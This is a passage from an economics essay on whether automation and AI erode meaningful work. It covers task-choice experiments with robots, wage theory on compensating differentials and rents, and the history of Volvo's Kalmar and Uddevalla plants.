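| The participant assigned everyone's tasks | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |

Letting participants choose their own tasks made the job take 22% longer, and letting them assign everyone's tasks made it take 63% longer. Most of the extra time went to planning, which would matter less in a real job. Someone who spent an extra 78 seconds choosing her tasks once per eight-hour shift would lose less than 0.3% of her day. Assembly also took about 8% longer when participants chose their own tasks. This is a bigger problem because it would recur every time the team used the plan, adding roughly 40 minutes to an eight-hour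 day. However, participants planned only once under each arrangement and might have improved with practice.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks. One found planning for three "a headache". But another preferred to pick the more enjoyable tasks, even if the job took slightly longer, and a third thought there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Some suggested that the robot assign tasks but let people overrule it if they were bored or overwhelmed.

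The result is weaker evidence against choice than it seems. The researchers had told participants to finish quickly, so a good plan was part of doing well. Many of the questions were about the robot, and people may have been impressed that it could plan. Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 24 people, replacing the robot with a human who pretended to plan but secretly relied on the same software. This time, participants' answers differed between the three arrangements on only two questions, about the team's performance and speed. People still rated the team most highly when they had no say, but they no longer clearly preferred to give up control.

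When participants working with the robot had a choice, they gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. An employer therefore can't assume that workers who have a choice will do less work.

### Letting people overrule the machine

Tausch (2021), in *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction*, reports medium to large benefits from giving workers influence, based on two experiments. In the first, 151 online participants imagined making lollipops with a robot. For some, either management or the robot had already split the eight steps evenly. Others divided the steps themselves, except for one that the robot couldn't do.

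People who decided how to split the work felt more autonomy and a stronger sense of completing a whole piece of work than people for whom management or the robot decided. They were also more satisfied with the decision process and the resulting split. Who decided accounted for 18% of the variation in satisfaction with the process. Results did not detectably differ between the management and robot groups, although about 40% of people in the robot group thought the company had made the decision.

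People who had divided the steps themselves were more satisfied with their output, even though everyone read that they had produced 10,000 lollipops by the end of the day. Because that number was fixed, the experiment can't show whether letting workers choose lowers output.

When participants had no say, they were more satisfied with the process if they trusted the decision-maker and thought its criteria were appropriate. Those two judgements accounted for nearly half of the variation in their satisfaction. An employer who can't offer a choice might therefore make workers more satisfied with the process by explaining the decision. However, people who were already satisfied may have given higher ratings to everything.

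In the second experiment, 87 people made goods with a real robot in a laboratory. A computer system assigned the tasks for one group and suggested a split that a second group could change, while a third group decided for themselves. People who decided for themselves felt more autonomy and control over the process but reported more mental effort. Satisfaction with the process seemed lowest among those with no influence. When the system was involved, satisfaction depended on how much people trusted it. The extra mental effort is the only drawback of choosing that the summary of the results identifies, but the summary doesn't mention output.

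Letting people change a suggested split is close to the compromise some of the Lego builders wanted. It could be a good default for AI too, since workers could accept the suggestion without planning anything, or take back a task they care about.

### What factory workers gave the robot

Schmidbauer and colleagues set up a robot arm at an Austrian electronics manufacturer and asked 25 of its employees, most of them from production, to assemble a timing relay. Either the worker or the robot could do 13 of the 18 assembly tasks. Each employee did the assembly twice, once choosing freely which of those 13 tasks to do and once under leftover allocation, which gave the worker only four tasks.

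Eighteen of the 25 participants preferred to choose. They felt more competent and more in control when they did, and were more satisfied with how the tasks were divided. They found the work more physically demanding, probably because most of them kept more of it, but their overall workload ratings didn't change. Unlike the participants in Tausch's online experiment, they were no more satisfied with the result. They also thought they and the robot worked together better under leftover allocation.

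The researchers set no targets for speed or quality and didn't measure how long the assembly took, but they did count errors. When workers chose their tasks, they made five mistakes that had to be corrected, compared with one under leftover allocation, although they also did more tasks and so had more chances to make mistakes. Including the robot's failures, the total was nine in each case.

Workers tended to keep checking tasks, such as comparing a circuit board with the order list, and to give the robot tasks that involved picking up and assembling parts. This preference is compatible with Bainbridge's warning about monitoring, because comparing a board with a list is a short task with its own result, whereas an operator watching an automated process may have nothing to do for hours.

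Before starting, the workers had ranked all 18 tasks by how much they would like to do them. They agreed very little (0.15 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings), so no fixed split would have suited everyone. Their choices also didn't always match their rankings. On average, they ranked placing the circuit board in the test fixture among the tasks they most wanted to keep, but most of them gave it to the robot. When asked how they decided, they often said they considered whether they or the robot would be better at the task, which is the principle behind Fitts's list.

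Workers who choose freely therefore don't necessarily divide tasks by how meaningful they are. A worker may give up a task she likes because she thinks the machine does it better, or because she is curious how it will perform. Four of the 25 gave the robot every task they could. All of them were working with this kind of robot for the first time, and their choices might have changed as they got used to it.

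### Better tasks or the right to decide?

Workers who choose their tasks may be more satisfied because they get tasks they like, or because they value making the decision. If they mainly want tasks they like, a manager or a well-informed AI could assign them. Schmidbauer and Schlund suggest that software could eventually learn each worker's preferences from her past choices and recommend a split. But if workers mainly value deciding, having someone else assign the tasks would take that away, even if the assignments matched their preferences perfectly.

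An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing three groups:

- Group A gets a standard split.
- Group B gets the split each person would have chosen, but believes that someone else decided.
- Group C chooses.

If S is a group's average satisfaction, then:

S_C − S_A = (S_B − S_A) + (S_C − S_B)

The first term on the right is the benefit of having better tasks, and the second is the benefit of choosing them oneself. None of the experiments on choosing tasks had a group like B, so they can measure only the sum of the two benefits.

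The factory workers were more satisfied with how tasks were divided, but no more satisfied with doing the tasks. If they had mainly gained better tasks, they should have enjoyed the work more, so the result suggests they valued deciding. However, most of them found the robot too slow, which could have spoiled the work under both arrangements.

In Tausch's online experiment, the 50 people who had a choice came up with 37 different splits, and which tasks they kept made no clear difference to their satisfaction. The tasks may still have mattered a great deal, because if everyone picked the ones that suited them, they could all have been equally satisfied with very different splits.

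Experiments can also give people control without changing their tasks. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. Some worked with the robot at a fixed speed, some could adjust its speed with buttons, and others had a robot that adjusted its speed automatically to how close they were. People who set the speed reported more autonomy, which can't have come from better tasks, but they found the work more demanding. The automatic version was the fastest in every trial, and people using it reported becoming more absorbed in their work. With so few participants, the comparison is only exploratory, but it suggests that control can increase autonomy without making the work better in other ways.

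Workers may also value control over when and how they do their tasks. Rosen, Wischniewski and Bengler (2025), in *Designing tasks in human-robot interaction*, tested 112 people on an assembly line with two robots, varying how much freedom they had over timing, methods and decisions. Combining all three freedoms improved their experience, and freedom over timing was especially valuable when the tasks were highly standardised. In the studio, the designer could choose when to do her invoices, and they would all still get done.

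### What would choice cost in a real job?

Letting the designer choose her tasks could have the same result as the meaning-first rule, because she enjoys the sketching while the studio pays for the lost invoices. If she values sketching at $6 an hour, choosing to sketch all day would be worthwhile overall only if the right to decide were worth at least $32 a day to her, apart from the sketching.

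Limiting the choice would reduce the risk. If the studio let the same designer decide how to spend only three hours a day, that right would have to be worth just $12 a day to her. A little choice might give workers much of the feeling of control, but the experiments didn't vary how many tasks people could choose.

The amounts in a real job would depend on how people behave after the first day. Each run of the Lego experiment took about 15 minutes, and the online experiment took less than 12 minutes on average. Over months, workers might get better at planning, or they might tire of it and accept whatever the software suggested. They might also lose skills they had stopped using, as Bainbridge warned. A designer who left all her sketching to the AI for a year might find it harder to take back.

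Choices in a laboratory also have no effect on anyone's pay or job, whereas a real employee may keep dull tasks to protect her position. In a larger studio, two designers might both want to draw the same sketches. The Lego builders could assign work to their assistant without negotiating, because the assistant was one of the researchers.

The results for robots may not apply to AI agents, even if people like choosing in both cases. The factory workers kept the checking and gave the lifting to robots, but desk work involves no lifting, and an AI agent can do the checking. The experiments also measured satisfaction, control and autonomy, not meaningfulness. Under Hackman and Oldham's model, greater autonomy should increase motivation somewhat, but workers who choose their tasks might still find none of them worth doing.

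## Do wages and markets already take meaning into account?

Workers who can't choose their tasks can often choose their employer. If a job with more meaningful tasks attracts applicants at lower pay, an employer saves money by offering it, and nobody has to measure how meaningful the tasks are. Some workers do accept less pay for work they value. But an employer deciding between a worker and a machine looks at the worker's wage, so the market keeps meaningful work with people only to the extent that its meaning lowers the wage.

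### How a market could price meaning

The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the standard theory of compensating differentials in 1986. Suppose several studios compete for designers, and those that let a designer sketch all day pay $10 an hour less because she no longer does invoicing. A designer who values sketching at $15 an hour takes the sketching job and is $5 an hour better off, while one who values it at $6 keeps the job with invoicing. The net-cost rule would give the same result, but in this market a designer who exaggerates her love of sketching takes the pay cut herself.

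Employers also differ in how much an amenity costs them. A studio whose clients like hand-drawn sketches might lose only $4 an hour by letting its designer sketch. If designers will accept $10 an hour less in order to sketch, the studio saves $6 an hour. In Rosen's theory, the employers who can provide an amenity most cheaply therefore tend to hire the workers who value it most. The wage discount measures what the amenity is worth to a worker who is only just willing to take the job. Others who take the job would have given up more pay for the amenity, and they keep the difference.

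The philosopher Robert Nozick used similar reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to answer the complaint that capitalism denies people meaningful work. If reorganising a factory to make its work more meaningful raised output, owners would do it for the profit. If output stayed the same, they would do it to attract workers. If output fell, workers could accept lower wages, or customers could pay more for goods made that way. On this view, if neither workers nor customers will cover the cost, they value the money more than the added meaning.

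The argument holds only if wages can adjust and employers offer workers a real choice. Labor markets set pay for whole jobs, so a designer who would take a pay cut to design only logos may not find a studio offering that job. How much pay she is willing to give up also depends on what she can afford.

### Do people accept less for work they value?

Comparing the pay of different people is a poor test of the theory because able workers tend to get both better pay and more interesting work, which can hide any wage discount for interesting work. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once. Only some of the employers would let them publish their own research.

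Suppose a star biologist is offered $120,000 for a job that doesn't allow publishing and $90,000 for one that does, while a less sought-after colleague is offered $80,000 and $60,000 for the same two kinds of job. If the star takes the job with publishing and the colleague takes the one without, publishing seems to raise pay by $10,000. However, each person was offered 25% less for the job with publishing, which matches the average discount Stern found. The discount remained when Stern left out academic jobs, but the result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

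Scientists' taste for research could be worth more than 25%. Employers that take part in open science may get earlier access to commercially useful discoveries and share some of the gain with their staff. That would raise pay and hide part of what scientists give up.

But publishing also builds a reputation that can help a scientist get her next job, a benefit that has little to do with meaning. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach used a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists to estimate how much extra pay they would want for an industry job that restricted publishing. The amounts varied widely, and some scientists would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Other things being equal, those who valued publishing mainly for their careers wanted less extra pay than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. Career prospects are therefore unlikely to explain the whole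 pay discount. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more, so an employer that restricts publishing may find the best researchers hardest to attract.

Scientists may be unusual, since many chose research because they love it. But Cassar and Meier reviewed evidence on workers more generally and found that nonmonetary features of jobs substantially affect how satisfied and productive people are and how much they are willing to work. They also note that entrepreneurs often earn low returns for the risks they take. Some may accept this in exchange for independence or purpose, while others may have overestimated their chances of success.

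Laboratory experiments can change the meaning of a task while keeping the task and the pay the same. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) treated work as meaningful if another person acknowledged it or if it had some point. In their Lego experiment, they paid people to build figures, with less pay for each additional one. People stopped sooner if the experimenter took their finished figures apart in front of them, which means they needed higher pay to keep doing pointless work.

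The value of meaning can also change with the setting. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, discusses an experiment in which meaning and recognition were substitutes. It concludes that nonmonetary incentives are more sensitive to the work environment than monetary ones. A worker may therefore accept lower pay for a meaningful job and later find that a new boss or a new machine has removed the meaning.

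It is harder to tell whether wages across the economy reflect meaning. In the British survey behind *What Makes Work Meaningful*, the correlation between pay and meaningfulness was close to zero, according to the research institute IFOW. Compensating differentials, the lower wages workers accept for more meaningful jobs, would push the correlation down, while more capable workers getting jobs that are better in every respect would push it up. The two effects could cancel out, or both could be small. Within the multinational in the "Meaning at Work" experiment, however, employees who found less meaning in their work tended to earn more.

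### What would it take to make people quit?

In a larger survey, *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) studied the value of work by asking people what it would take for them to stop working. The survey covered 8,234 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The 7,106 with jobs considered hypothetical offers of a guaranteed income if they quit, with benefits such as healthcare and pensions unchanged. The offers rose from 60% to 120% of their current salary in steps of 10 percentage points.

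A slight majority would have quit if the offer was 80% of their salary or less, and about three-quarters if it was 100% or less. One in five refused even 120%. Jacobs also grouped workers by which benefits of work they rated most important.

| What the worker values most | Share of classified workers | Refused an income of 120% of salary | Median income needed to quit, as a share of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
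| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 23% | 90% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 80% |
| Belonging and meeting people | 23% | 17% | 80% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | 70% |

The groups probably overstate how many people put meaning above pay. About a third of the classified workers gave their highest rating to two or three kinds of benefit, and Jacobs assigned each of them to whichever of those benefits fewer people had rated that highly. As a result, workers who gave both pay and another benefit the maximum rating were never put in the pay group.

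Jacobs's model shows what the answers measure:

Income needed to quit = salary + (other benefits of the job − other benefits of not working)

Someone who earns $60,000 a year and would quit if she were paid $48,000 a year not to work values her life outside work $12,000 a year more than everything the job gives her besides pay. By this measure, even among the people who cared most about purpose, half would have been better off leaving their jobs if they were paid 90% of their salary not to work. But many of them expected to find purpose elsewhere, and 57% said they would volunteer or care for others.

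An employer therefore can't use the survey to work out how much pay people would give up for more meaningful work. A compensating differential is the difference in pay between two jobs, whereas Jacobs compared having a job with not having one. The designer might stop working at either studio in exchange for 80% of her salary, and still accept a large pay cut to move from invoicing to sketching.

Comparing the groups comes closer to isolating meaning. Jacobs estimated how much more income the purpose-motivated workers needed to quit than those who cared most about pay, after accounting for differences such as income, occupation, age and country. If he left out everyone who refused 120% of their salary, the gap was only 1.85% of salary, or $1,110 a year for someone earning $60,000. But that removes the people most attached to their jobs, who were more common in the purpose group. With a model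 that allows for the missing answers, the gap was 5.77%, or $3,462. Assuming that the refusers would have quit for double their salary raised it to 10.36%, or $6,216. By comparison, Stern's 25% discount would cost the same person $15,000.

Some workers might have refused because they expected large pay rises, but the youngest workers, who presumably had the most raises ahead of them, needed the least income to quit. The refusal rate was highest in India, at 29%, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. The Indian respondents were surveyed online and were mostly urban graduates, so their answers are weak evidence about Indian workers in general.

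The refusals suggest that many workers get far more from their jobs than their pay reflects. Someone who earns $60,000 and turns down $72,000 to stop working values the job, apart from its pay, at least $12,000 more than what she would do instead. A perfectly informed employer might be able to pay her less, unless a competitor offered similar work. But if a machine could replace her for $55,000, it will look like a saving to her employer. She keeps the job only if she learns about the machine in time and can offer to take a pay cut.

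### A machine can remove meaning without being used

Even if wages adjust perfectly, markets can fail to protect meaning. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans assumes that workers value both producing something useful and personally making a difference. Once a machine can do the same task, the result is as useful as before, but it no longer depends on the worker. Her job becomes less meaningful even if her employer never buys the machine.

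Suppose a hospital translator would want $20 an hour for work that meant nothing to her. She accepts $14 because she values helping patients at $3 an hour and being the person who makes the difference at another $3. A company then invents software that could replace her for $16 an hour. If she still felt the same about her work, the hospital would keep her because she would cost $2 less. But now that patients could manage without her, she wants $17, so the hospital switches to the software.

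The hospital has made the cheaper choice, but the invention has left everyone together $2 an hour worse off. Counting both the translator's time and what she got out of the work, an hour of translation cost $14 before the invention and costs $16 now. The translator loses nothing if she can earn $20 an hour for neutral work elsewhere, because $14 plus $6 of meaning was worth the same to her.

Software that is too expensive to use can do even more damage. If it cost $18 an hour, the hospital would keep the translator and pay her $17, which is $3 more than it paid for the same translations before the software was invented.

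Who bears the loss depends on the contract. Suppose the translator already earned $16 under an old agreement, $2 more than the least she would have accepted. After the $18 software is invented, she needs $17 to stay, so the hospital has to raise her pay by only $1. She bears the other $2 of lost meaning. A wage survey would still show an improvement, because her pay rose.

An outside developer can profit from this because its price only has to beat what the hospital's alternative costs after the software is invented. The hospital would not have paid $16 an hour for software when a translator cost $14. Now that she costs $17, the developer can charge almost that much. If each hour costs the developer $16 to provide, it earns up to $1. The hospital pays $3 more than it used to, of which $1 is the developer's profit and $2 benefits nobody.

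Across a million hours of translation a year, the developer would earn $1 million and hospitals would lose $3 million. If the software cost $500,000 to develop, the developer would recover that in six months, even though the world would be better off without the software.

The same incentive can lead developers to automate meaningful tasks. Suppose the developer could instead automate a dull filing job that pays $20 an hour, at a cost of $19.50 an hour. That would benefit society by 50 cents an hour, all of which the developer could keep. But translation offers a profit of $1, so the developer automates translation. Gans finds that developers can therefore favour automating the more meaningful, lower-paid task, although such tasks would normally be poor targets because people do them so cheaply.

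The developer can charge for lost meaning only if wages respond to it. If the translator's contract fixed her pay at $14 and she couldn't leave, the hospital would have no reason to pay more than $14 for software. According to SmarterArticles, an earlier version of the paper found that a firm building a machine for its own use takes account of its own workers' loss. The newer version adds that the loss at firms that don't adopt the machine remains an externality whoever invents it. So a hospital that developed the software itself would have no reason to consider translators at other hospitals.

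In the earlier version, Gans also found that a developer may profit from demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the demonstration makes human work less attractive, even though it doesn't improve the machine's output.

One could object that some of this lost meaning rested on a mistake. If software could already do the translator's job and she hadn't heard of it, she learns the truth from a demonstration, and it isn't obvious that a good policy would keep it from her. But if the software is new, she was right to think that patients depended on her until someone invented it.

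Jacobs found a pattern that may reflect this kind of loss. The more likely workers thought AI was to replace them, the less income they needed to quit. For each standard deviation increase in the perceived threat, that income fell by 3.4% of salary among workers who cared most about purpose, compared with 2.1% among those who cared most about pay. If AI makes a job less meaningful, people who work for its meaning should need less income to quit. But anyone who expects to lose their job has good reason to take a guaranteed income, and pessimistic people may both fear AI and settle for less. The fall was also largest, at 4.0%, among workers who valued the company of others, which isn't the kind of meaning in Gans's model.

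### When adequate work becomes much easier

AI can also lead a firm to remove judgment from a job without giving any tasks to a machine. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model an employer who can see whether work turned out well but not how much effort went into it. They call a job good if it relies on the worker's discretion and rewards high effort, and bad if it is narrower and the employer accepts adequate work at low pay.

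Suppose a writer's report is worth 7 to a firm if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Careful work always succeeds, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 4. Adequate work succeeds half the time, and the effort is as bad for her as losing 2. She has no better option elsewhere, and the firm can't fine her if the report fails.

If the firm wants careful work, it must pay enough for success to make the extra effort worthwhile. Let w be the payment for a successful report, q the chance of success with adequate work, and c_H and c_L the effort costs of careful and adequate work. The writer will be careful if:

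w − c_H ≥ qw − c_L, which means that w ≥ (c_H − c_L) / (1 − q)

Before AI, this gives a payment of at least (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4, which also just covers her effort. AI then reduces the effort of careful work from 4 to 3.5 and that of adequate work from 2 to 1. Under the old contract, careful work would leave her with 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. Adequate work would earn the payment half the time and leave her with 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 on average, so she would stop being careful.

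The firm can restore her motivation only by raising the payment to (3.5 − 1) / 0.5 = 5, or it can pay a flat wage of 1 and accept that half the reports will fail.

| Job | Average value of output | Pay | Firm's profit | Writer's pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good job before AI | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Bad job before AI | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Good job with AI | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Bad job with AI | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |

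Before AI, the firm earns more from the good job. With AI, it switches to the bad job, and its profit falls from 3 to 2.5. The writer's pay falls from 4 to 1, but so does her effort, so by this measure she is no worse off. Careful work would now create more value than before, at 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. The firm gives that up because it would have to pay the writer 1.5 more than is needed to compensate her for her effort.

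The firm would be better off if AI had never become available, but it may be unable to stop its writers from using it. They can use a chatbot without telling anyone, and each has a reason to, because AI makes her work easier under any given contract. Fahn and colleagues think this is particularly likely in marketing, customer support, recruitment, software and data analysis.

In other cases, the firm gains and the worker loses. Suppose a successful report is worth 8, and AI cuts the cost of adequate work from 1.5 to 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged. Before AI, the firm pays 5 for careful work, which is 1 more than the writer's effort cost, and makes a profit of 3. With AI, it switches to the bad job, makes a profit of 3.5, and pays the writer only enough to cover her effort cost. She loses 1 and the firm gains only 0.5, so the firm's gain is too small to compensate her.

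The outcome depends on what the worker could get elsewhere. In the original example, suppose another option were worth 1 to her. The firm would have to pay 2 for adequate work, which would leave a profit of 1.5. Careful work would still cost 5 and leave a profit of 2, so the firm would keep the good job. But when good jobs become less profitable, firms in the model also create fewer vacancies, which makes workers' other options worse and bad jobs more attractive to employers.

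Fahn and colleagues' model doesn't include meaning, and its "good" and "bad" jobs may involve the same subject matter. But the good job offers more autonomy, which strongly affects motivation in Hackman and Oldham's formula. If the writer values that autonomy, she loses more than the table shows.

Meaning could also lead the firm to keep the good job. Suppose the writer's pride in careful work is worth 0.25 to her. Her net cost of working carefully falls to 3.25, so the firm needs to pay her only (3.25 − 1) / 0.5 = 4.5. Its profit from the good job rises to 2.5, the same as from the bad job, and any more pride would make the good job more profitable. Each unit of pride saves the firm 2 units of pay, so here meaning has more weight in the market than it has for the worker. But if her pride came from making a personal difference, the kind of loss that Gans describes could remove it just when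 the firm needed it most.

The model's result depends on AI helping more with adequate work than with excellent work. If AI cut both costs by 1, the writer would still be careful for a payment of 4. The firm would keep the good job and earn 3 as before, and the writer would be 1 better off. Fahn and colleagues base their assumption on studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI mainly helped people reach an acceptable standard. AI has since become much more capable, and it may now also help with the difficult step from acceptable to excellent work. Researchers could check the model's prediction that performance pay and pay gaps between colleagues should shrink among people who do the same tasks as before but have poor alternatives.

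### When a wage includes a rent

The good job with AI would have paid the writer 1.5 more than the least she would accept. Economists call this excess a rent. Rents can also come from bargaining, union contracts or licensing rules. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that rents can make automation look cheaper than it is.

A payslip doesn't show whether extra pay is a compensating differential or a rent. If a worker earns $5 an hour more than she could elsewhere because her job is unpleasant, the extra pay is a compensating differential. It makes up for the unpleasantness, which a machine would remove by taking over the job. If she earns $5 more because of a union contract, the extra pay is a rent, which is a transfer from her employer. Replacing her saves the employer that $5, but society as a whole gains nothing from the saving.

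The table compares four workers who could each earn $20 an hour in neutral work. A machine could do any of their jobs for $22 an hour.

| Job | Pay | Least the worker would accept | What the employer does | Effect on total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, no rent | $25 | $25 | Automates it | Gain of $3 |
| Neutral, $5 rent | $25 | $20 | Automates it | Loss of $2 |
| Meaningful, no rent | $14 | $14 | Keeps the worker | None |
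| Meaningful, $10 rent | $24 | $14 | Automates it | Loss of $8 |

In the two jobs without rents, compensating differentials lead the employer to the right decision, which is to give the unpleasant job to the machine and keep a person in the meaningful one. But meaning doesn't protect the worker earning $24, because her wage doesn't reflect how much she likes her job. Her employer saves $2 an hour by replacing her, and she loses $10.

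She and her employer would both be better off if they agreed on a wage between $14 and $22. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that such bargains don't happen and treat the rents as fixed, but they acknowledge that employment would be efficient if workers and firms could bargain over jobs as well as pay. A union might refuse such a bargain because a lower wage for one worker would weaken its position for everyone else, and a minimum wage could make the bargain illegal.

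Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for signs of this in American data from 1980 to 2016, when robots took over tasks such as welding and software took over clerical work. They estimated that automation displaced people from jobs that paid about 35% more than the workers' time was worth elsewhere. Among workers with similar backgrounds, automation reduced wages most for those between the 70th and 95th percentiles, which is what we would expect if it mainly removed jobs that paid such a premium.

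The cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of jobs that paid rents cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain. Replacing a worker whose high wage is mostly rent frees up time worth much less than the wage.

These estimates depend on telling rents apart from compensating differentials, which is difficult. The researchers treated a low quit rate as one sign of a high-rent job, but people may also stay in a job because they find it meaningful. They also used several other indicators, including how much pay people lose after being displaced, and their results held when they controlled for compensating differentials.

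The productivity figures don't include meaning. High-rent jobs, which pay workers more than it would take to keep them, may be no more meaningful than others on average, since pay and meaningfulness are almost uncorrelated in Britain. But a welder who loved his job and earned a union wage could lose both to a robot, even if he would have stayed for less than the robot cost.

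## Can the arrangement survive competition and cheaper AI?

A worker can sometimes keep a job she loves by accepting lower pay than a machine would cost, but she has to accept less each time machines get cheaper. Her employer is also under pressure, because a rival that gives the same task to a machine can cut its prices. Cheaper AI therefore makes meaningful work harder to pay for, even though it also lowers the value of the output people give up by doing it.

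### When a sketch sells for a dollar

In the studio, sketches and invoices were each worth $10. Suppose the designer's wage is $20 an hour, which is what she brought in by invoicing, and machine capacity then grows until sketches and invoices sell for $1 each.

| | Products sell for $10 | Products sell for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of invoicing earns | $20 | $2 |
| An hour of sketching earns | $10 | $1 |
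| Output lost if she sketches all day instead of invoicing | $80 | $8 |
| Gap between her wage and what an hour of sketching earns | $10 | $19 |

At the old prices, the designer who valued sketching at $6 an hour gave up $80 of output a day for $48 of meaning. Now she gives up only $8, so sketching brings a net benefit of $40 a day. But the studio would pay her $160 a day and get back $8. Moving her to invoices would barely help, because she would still bring in only $16, so the owner has a strong reason not to employ her at all.

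The loss to society is $8 a day only if invoicing is the most valuable other work she could do. If she could instead do nursing worth $20 an hour, her sketching costs society $19 an hour, the same as the studio's gap. Cheaper AI makes the arrangement cheap for society only once it has lowered the value of most of the work she could do. By then, she may need $20 an hour to live on even though no other employer would pay her that much.

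Four parties could cover the gap:

- The worker could accept $1 an hour, if she had another income. Even the designer who values sketching at $15 an hour can't pay rent with the pleasure of drawing.
- Customers could pay $20 for a hand-drawn sketch when a machine-made one costs $1.
- The owner could use profits from the machines. If the studio sells 1,000 machine-made items a day, the $152 shortfall comes to about 15 cents on each, and a rival with no designer could undercut it by that much.
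- The state could subsidise her work.

They could also share it. If she took $6 an hour less and customers paid $5 extra for each sketch, the owner or the state would have to pay the other $8.

### Volvo without the assembly line

Volvo once paid for more varied work in a competitive industry, although the cheaper alternative was an assembly line rather than AI. Its Kalmar plant, which opened in 1974, divided assembly among about twenty teams and moved the cars between them on automatic carriers. Volvo went further at Uddevalla, which opened in 1989. *Enriching Production* (Sandberg, 1995) recounts that the planners started from a design in which some 700 people would each repeat a two-minute task, and ended with 48 teams that built whole cars in work cycles of about two hours.

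Volvo had a commercial motive for improving its jobs. Sweden had almost full employment, and people didn't want to stay in repetitive jobs. Wage differences were small and social benefits were much the same everywhere, so a company couldn't easily make up for bad work with better pay and had to offer better work instead.

In a chapter of Sandberg's book, the management researcher Christian Berggren reports that Uddevalla took about 70 hours to assemble a car in its first year, 59 at the end of 1990 and 36 by late October 1992. The last figure roughly matched Volvo's main plant in Gothenburg, which used an assembly line. American buyers of 1992 models reported 124 problems per 100 cars from Uddevalla and 144 from Gothenburg. Kalmar did better still, and Berggren estimates that it needed five fewer hours than Gothenburg to assemble the same model. Volvo nevertheless announced in November 1992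 that it would close both smaller plants. Uddevalla stopped production in 1993 and Kalmar in 1994.

In *Designed for Learning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the management researchers Paul Adler and Robert Cole accepted that poor performance wasn't why Volvo was closing the plants. But they doubted that Uddevalla could have competed with NUMMI, a Californian plant owned by Toyota and General Motors, where each worker repeated a task that took about 60 seconds. NUMMI needed about 21 hours per car. Its teams wrote down the best method for every movement, so when one worker found an improvement, everyone could adopt it. Adler and Cole argued that individuals at Uddevalla learned a great deal but had no good way to pass it on.

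Berggren replied in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* that NUMMI's lead had other causes. Toyota's cars were easier to assemble and had more precise parts, while Uddevalla was running at half capacity with new methods. He thought the rate of improvement was a better test. Uddevalla had cut assembly time by an hour a month for two years, which is hard to explain if its teams weren't learning from one another.

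In a postscript, Adler and Cole adjusted the figures for differences such as the size of the cars, their optional equipment and staff absence.

| Assembly plants | Adjusted hours per car |
|---|---|
| European luxury makers, 1989 | 30.8 |
| Uddevalla, September 1992 | 25.9 |
| European volume makers, 1989 | 19.2 |
| Uddevalla's target for mid-1993 | 17.1 |
| Japanese luxury makers, 1989 | 9.1 |

They suspected that Uddevalla made its late progress because everyone knew the plant was in danger, and that the progress might not have lasted. The plant closed before anyone could find out. Even if Uddevalla had met its target, it would have needed nearly twice as many hours as the Japanese plants had needed four years earlier.

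The dispute over why Volvo closed the plants is easier to settle. Volvo had to cut capacity somewhere, and politics may explain why it chose Kalmar and Uddevalla. Sales of its large cars had fallen from 280,000 to 200,000 in three years. The two plants did only final assembly, and Gothenburg could absorb their work. Volvo expected to save 350 million kronor a year, but Berggren points out that 100 million of this was an accounting change, and that Uddevalla's own representatives put the saving at 50 million. He blames managers who believed in large plants, Gothenburg unions defending their members' jobs, and pressure from Renault, then Volvo's partner. A Belfer Center paper also attributes the closure to a power struggle inside the company.

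Customers may have covered part of Uddevalla's extra labor cost. Uddevalla needed nearly 17 more hours per car than the Japanese plants, or about 3,400 kronor at the 200 kronor an hour that Berggren uses for labor. The true figure was higher, because the adjusted hours leave out staff absence. But by November 1992, individual customers had specified 70% of Uddevalla's cars, compared with 35% of Gothenburg's. Those cars sold at full price, while dealers usually had to discount cars that weren't built to order by 3,000 to 4,000 kronor. Building to order also cut the time that finished cars stood unsold, which Berggren values at about 7,000 kronor a car.

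Those customers were paying for a car made to their own specification, however, not for how it was built. A competitor that could offer the same service from an assembly line would not have needed to copy the jobs. When Volvo's new chief executive visited Uddevalla, he praised the results and said that Gothenburg, which used an assembly line, would now have to offer the same service. Berggren doubted that the line could handle so much variety. General Motors advertised the humane working methods at its Saturn plant, but Volvo said little about Uddevalla's, so it never found out whether buyers cared.

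How much the workers gained is also uncertain. Adler and Cole thought Uddevalla would be the better place to work, but in a 1992 survey its employees were about as satisfied as those in Gothenburg. Managers attributed this to high expectations.

Volvo's experience suggests that meaningful work can be vulnerable when labor is plentiful, even if a company offering it matches an ordinary competitor's costs. When Swedish unemployment rose sharply in the early 1990s, Volvo no longer needed attractive jobs to find workers. If AI reduced demand for labor, many employers could lose this reason to make jobs attractive at the same time.

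### Does saved time go to better tasks?

An employer that keeps its staff still has to decide how they should use the time AI saves. In the WORKBank survey, the most common reason workers gave for wanting automation was to spend more time on valuable work, but their employers may prefer more output.

Until prices fall, an AI tool that speeds up a dull task also raises the cost of spending time on a meaningful one. Suppose an AI assistant doubles the designer's speed at invoicing while an invoice still sells for $10. She could finish her usual 16 invoices by lunchtime and sketch all afternoon. But an hour of invoicing now earns $40, so each hour she sketches instead costs the studio $30, up from $10.

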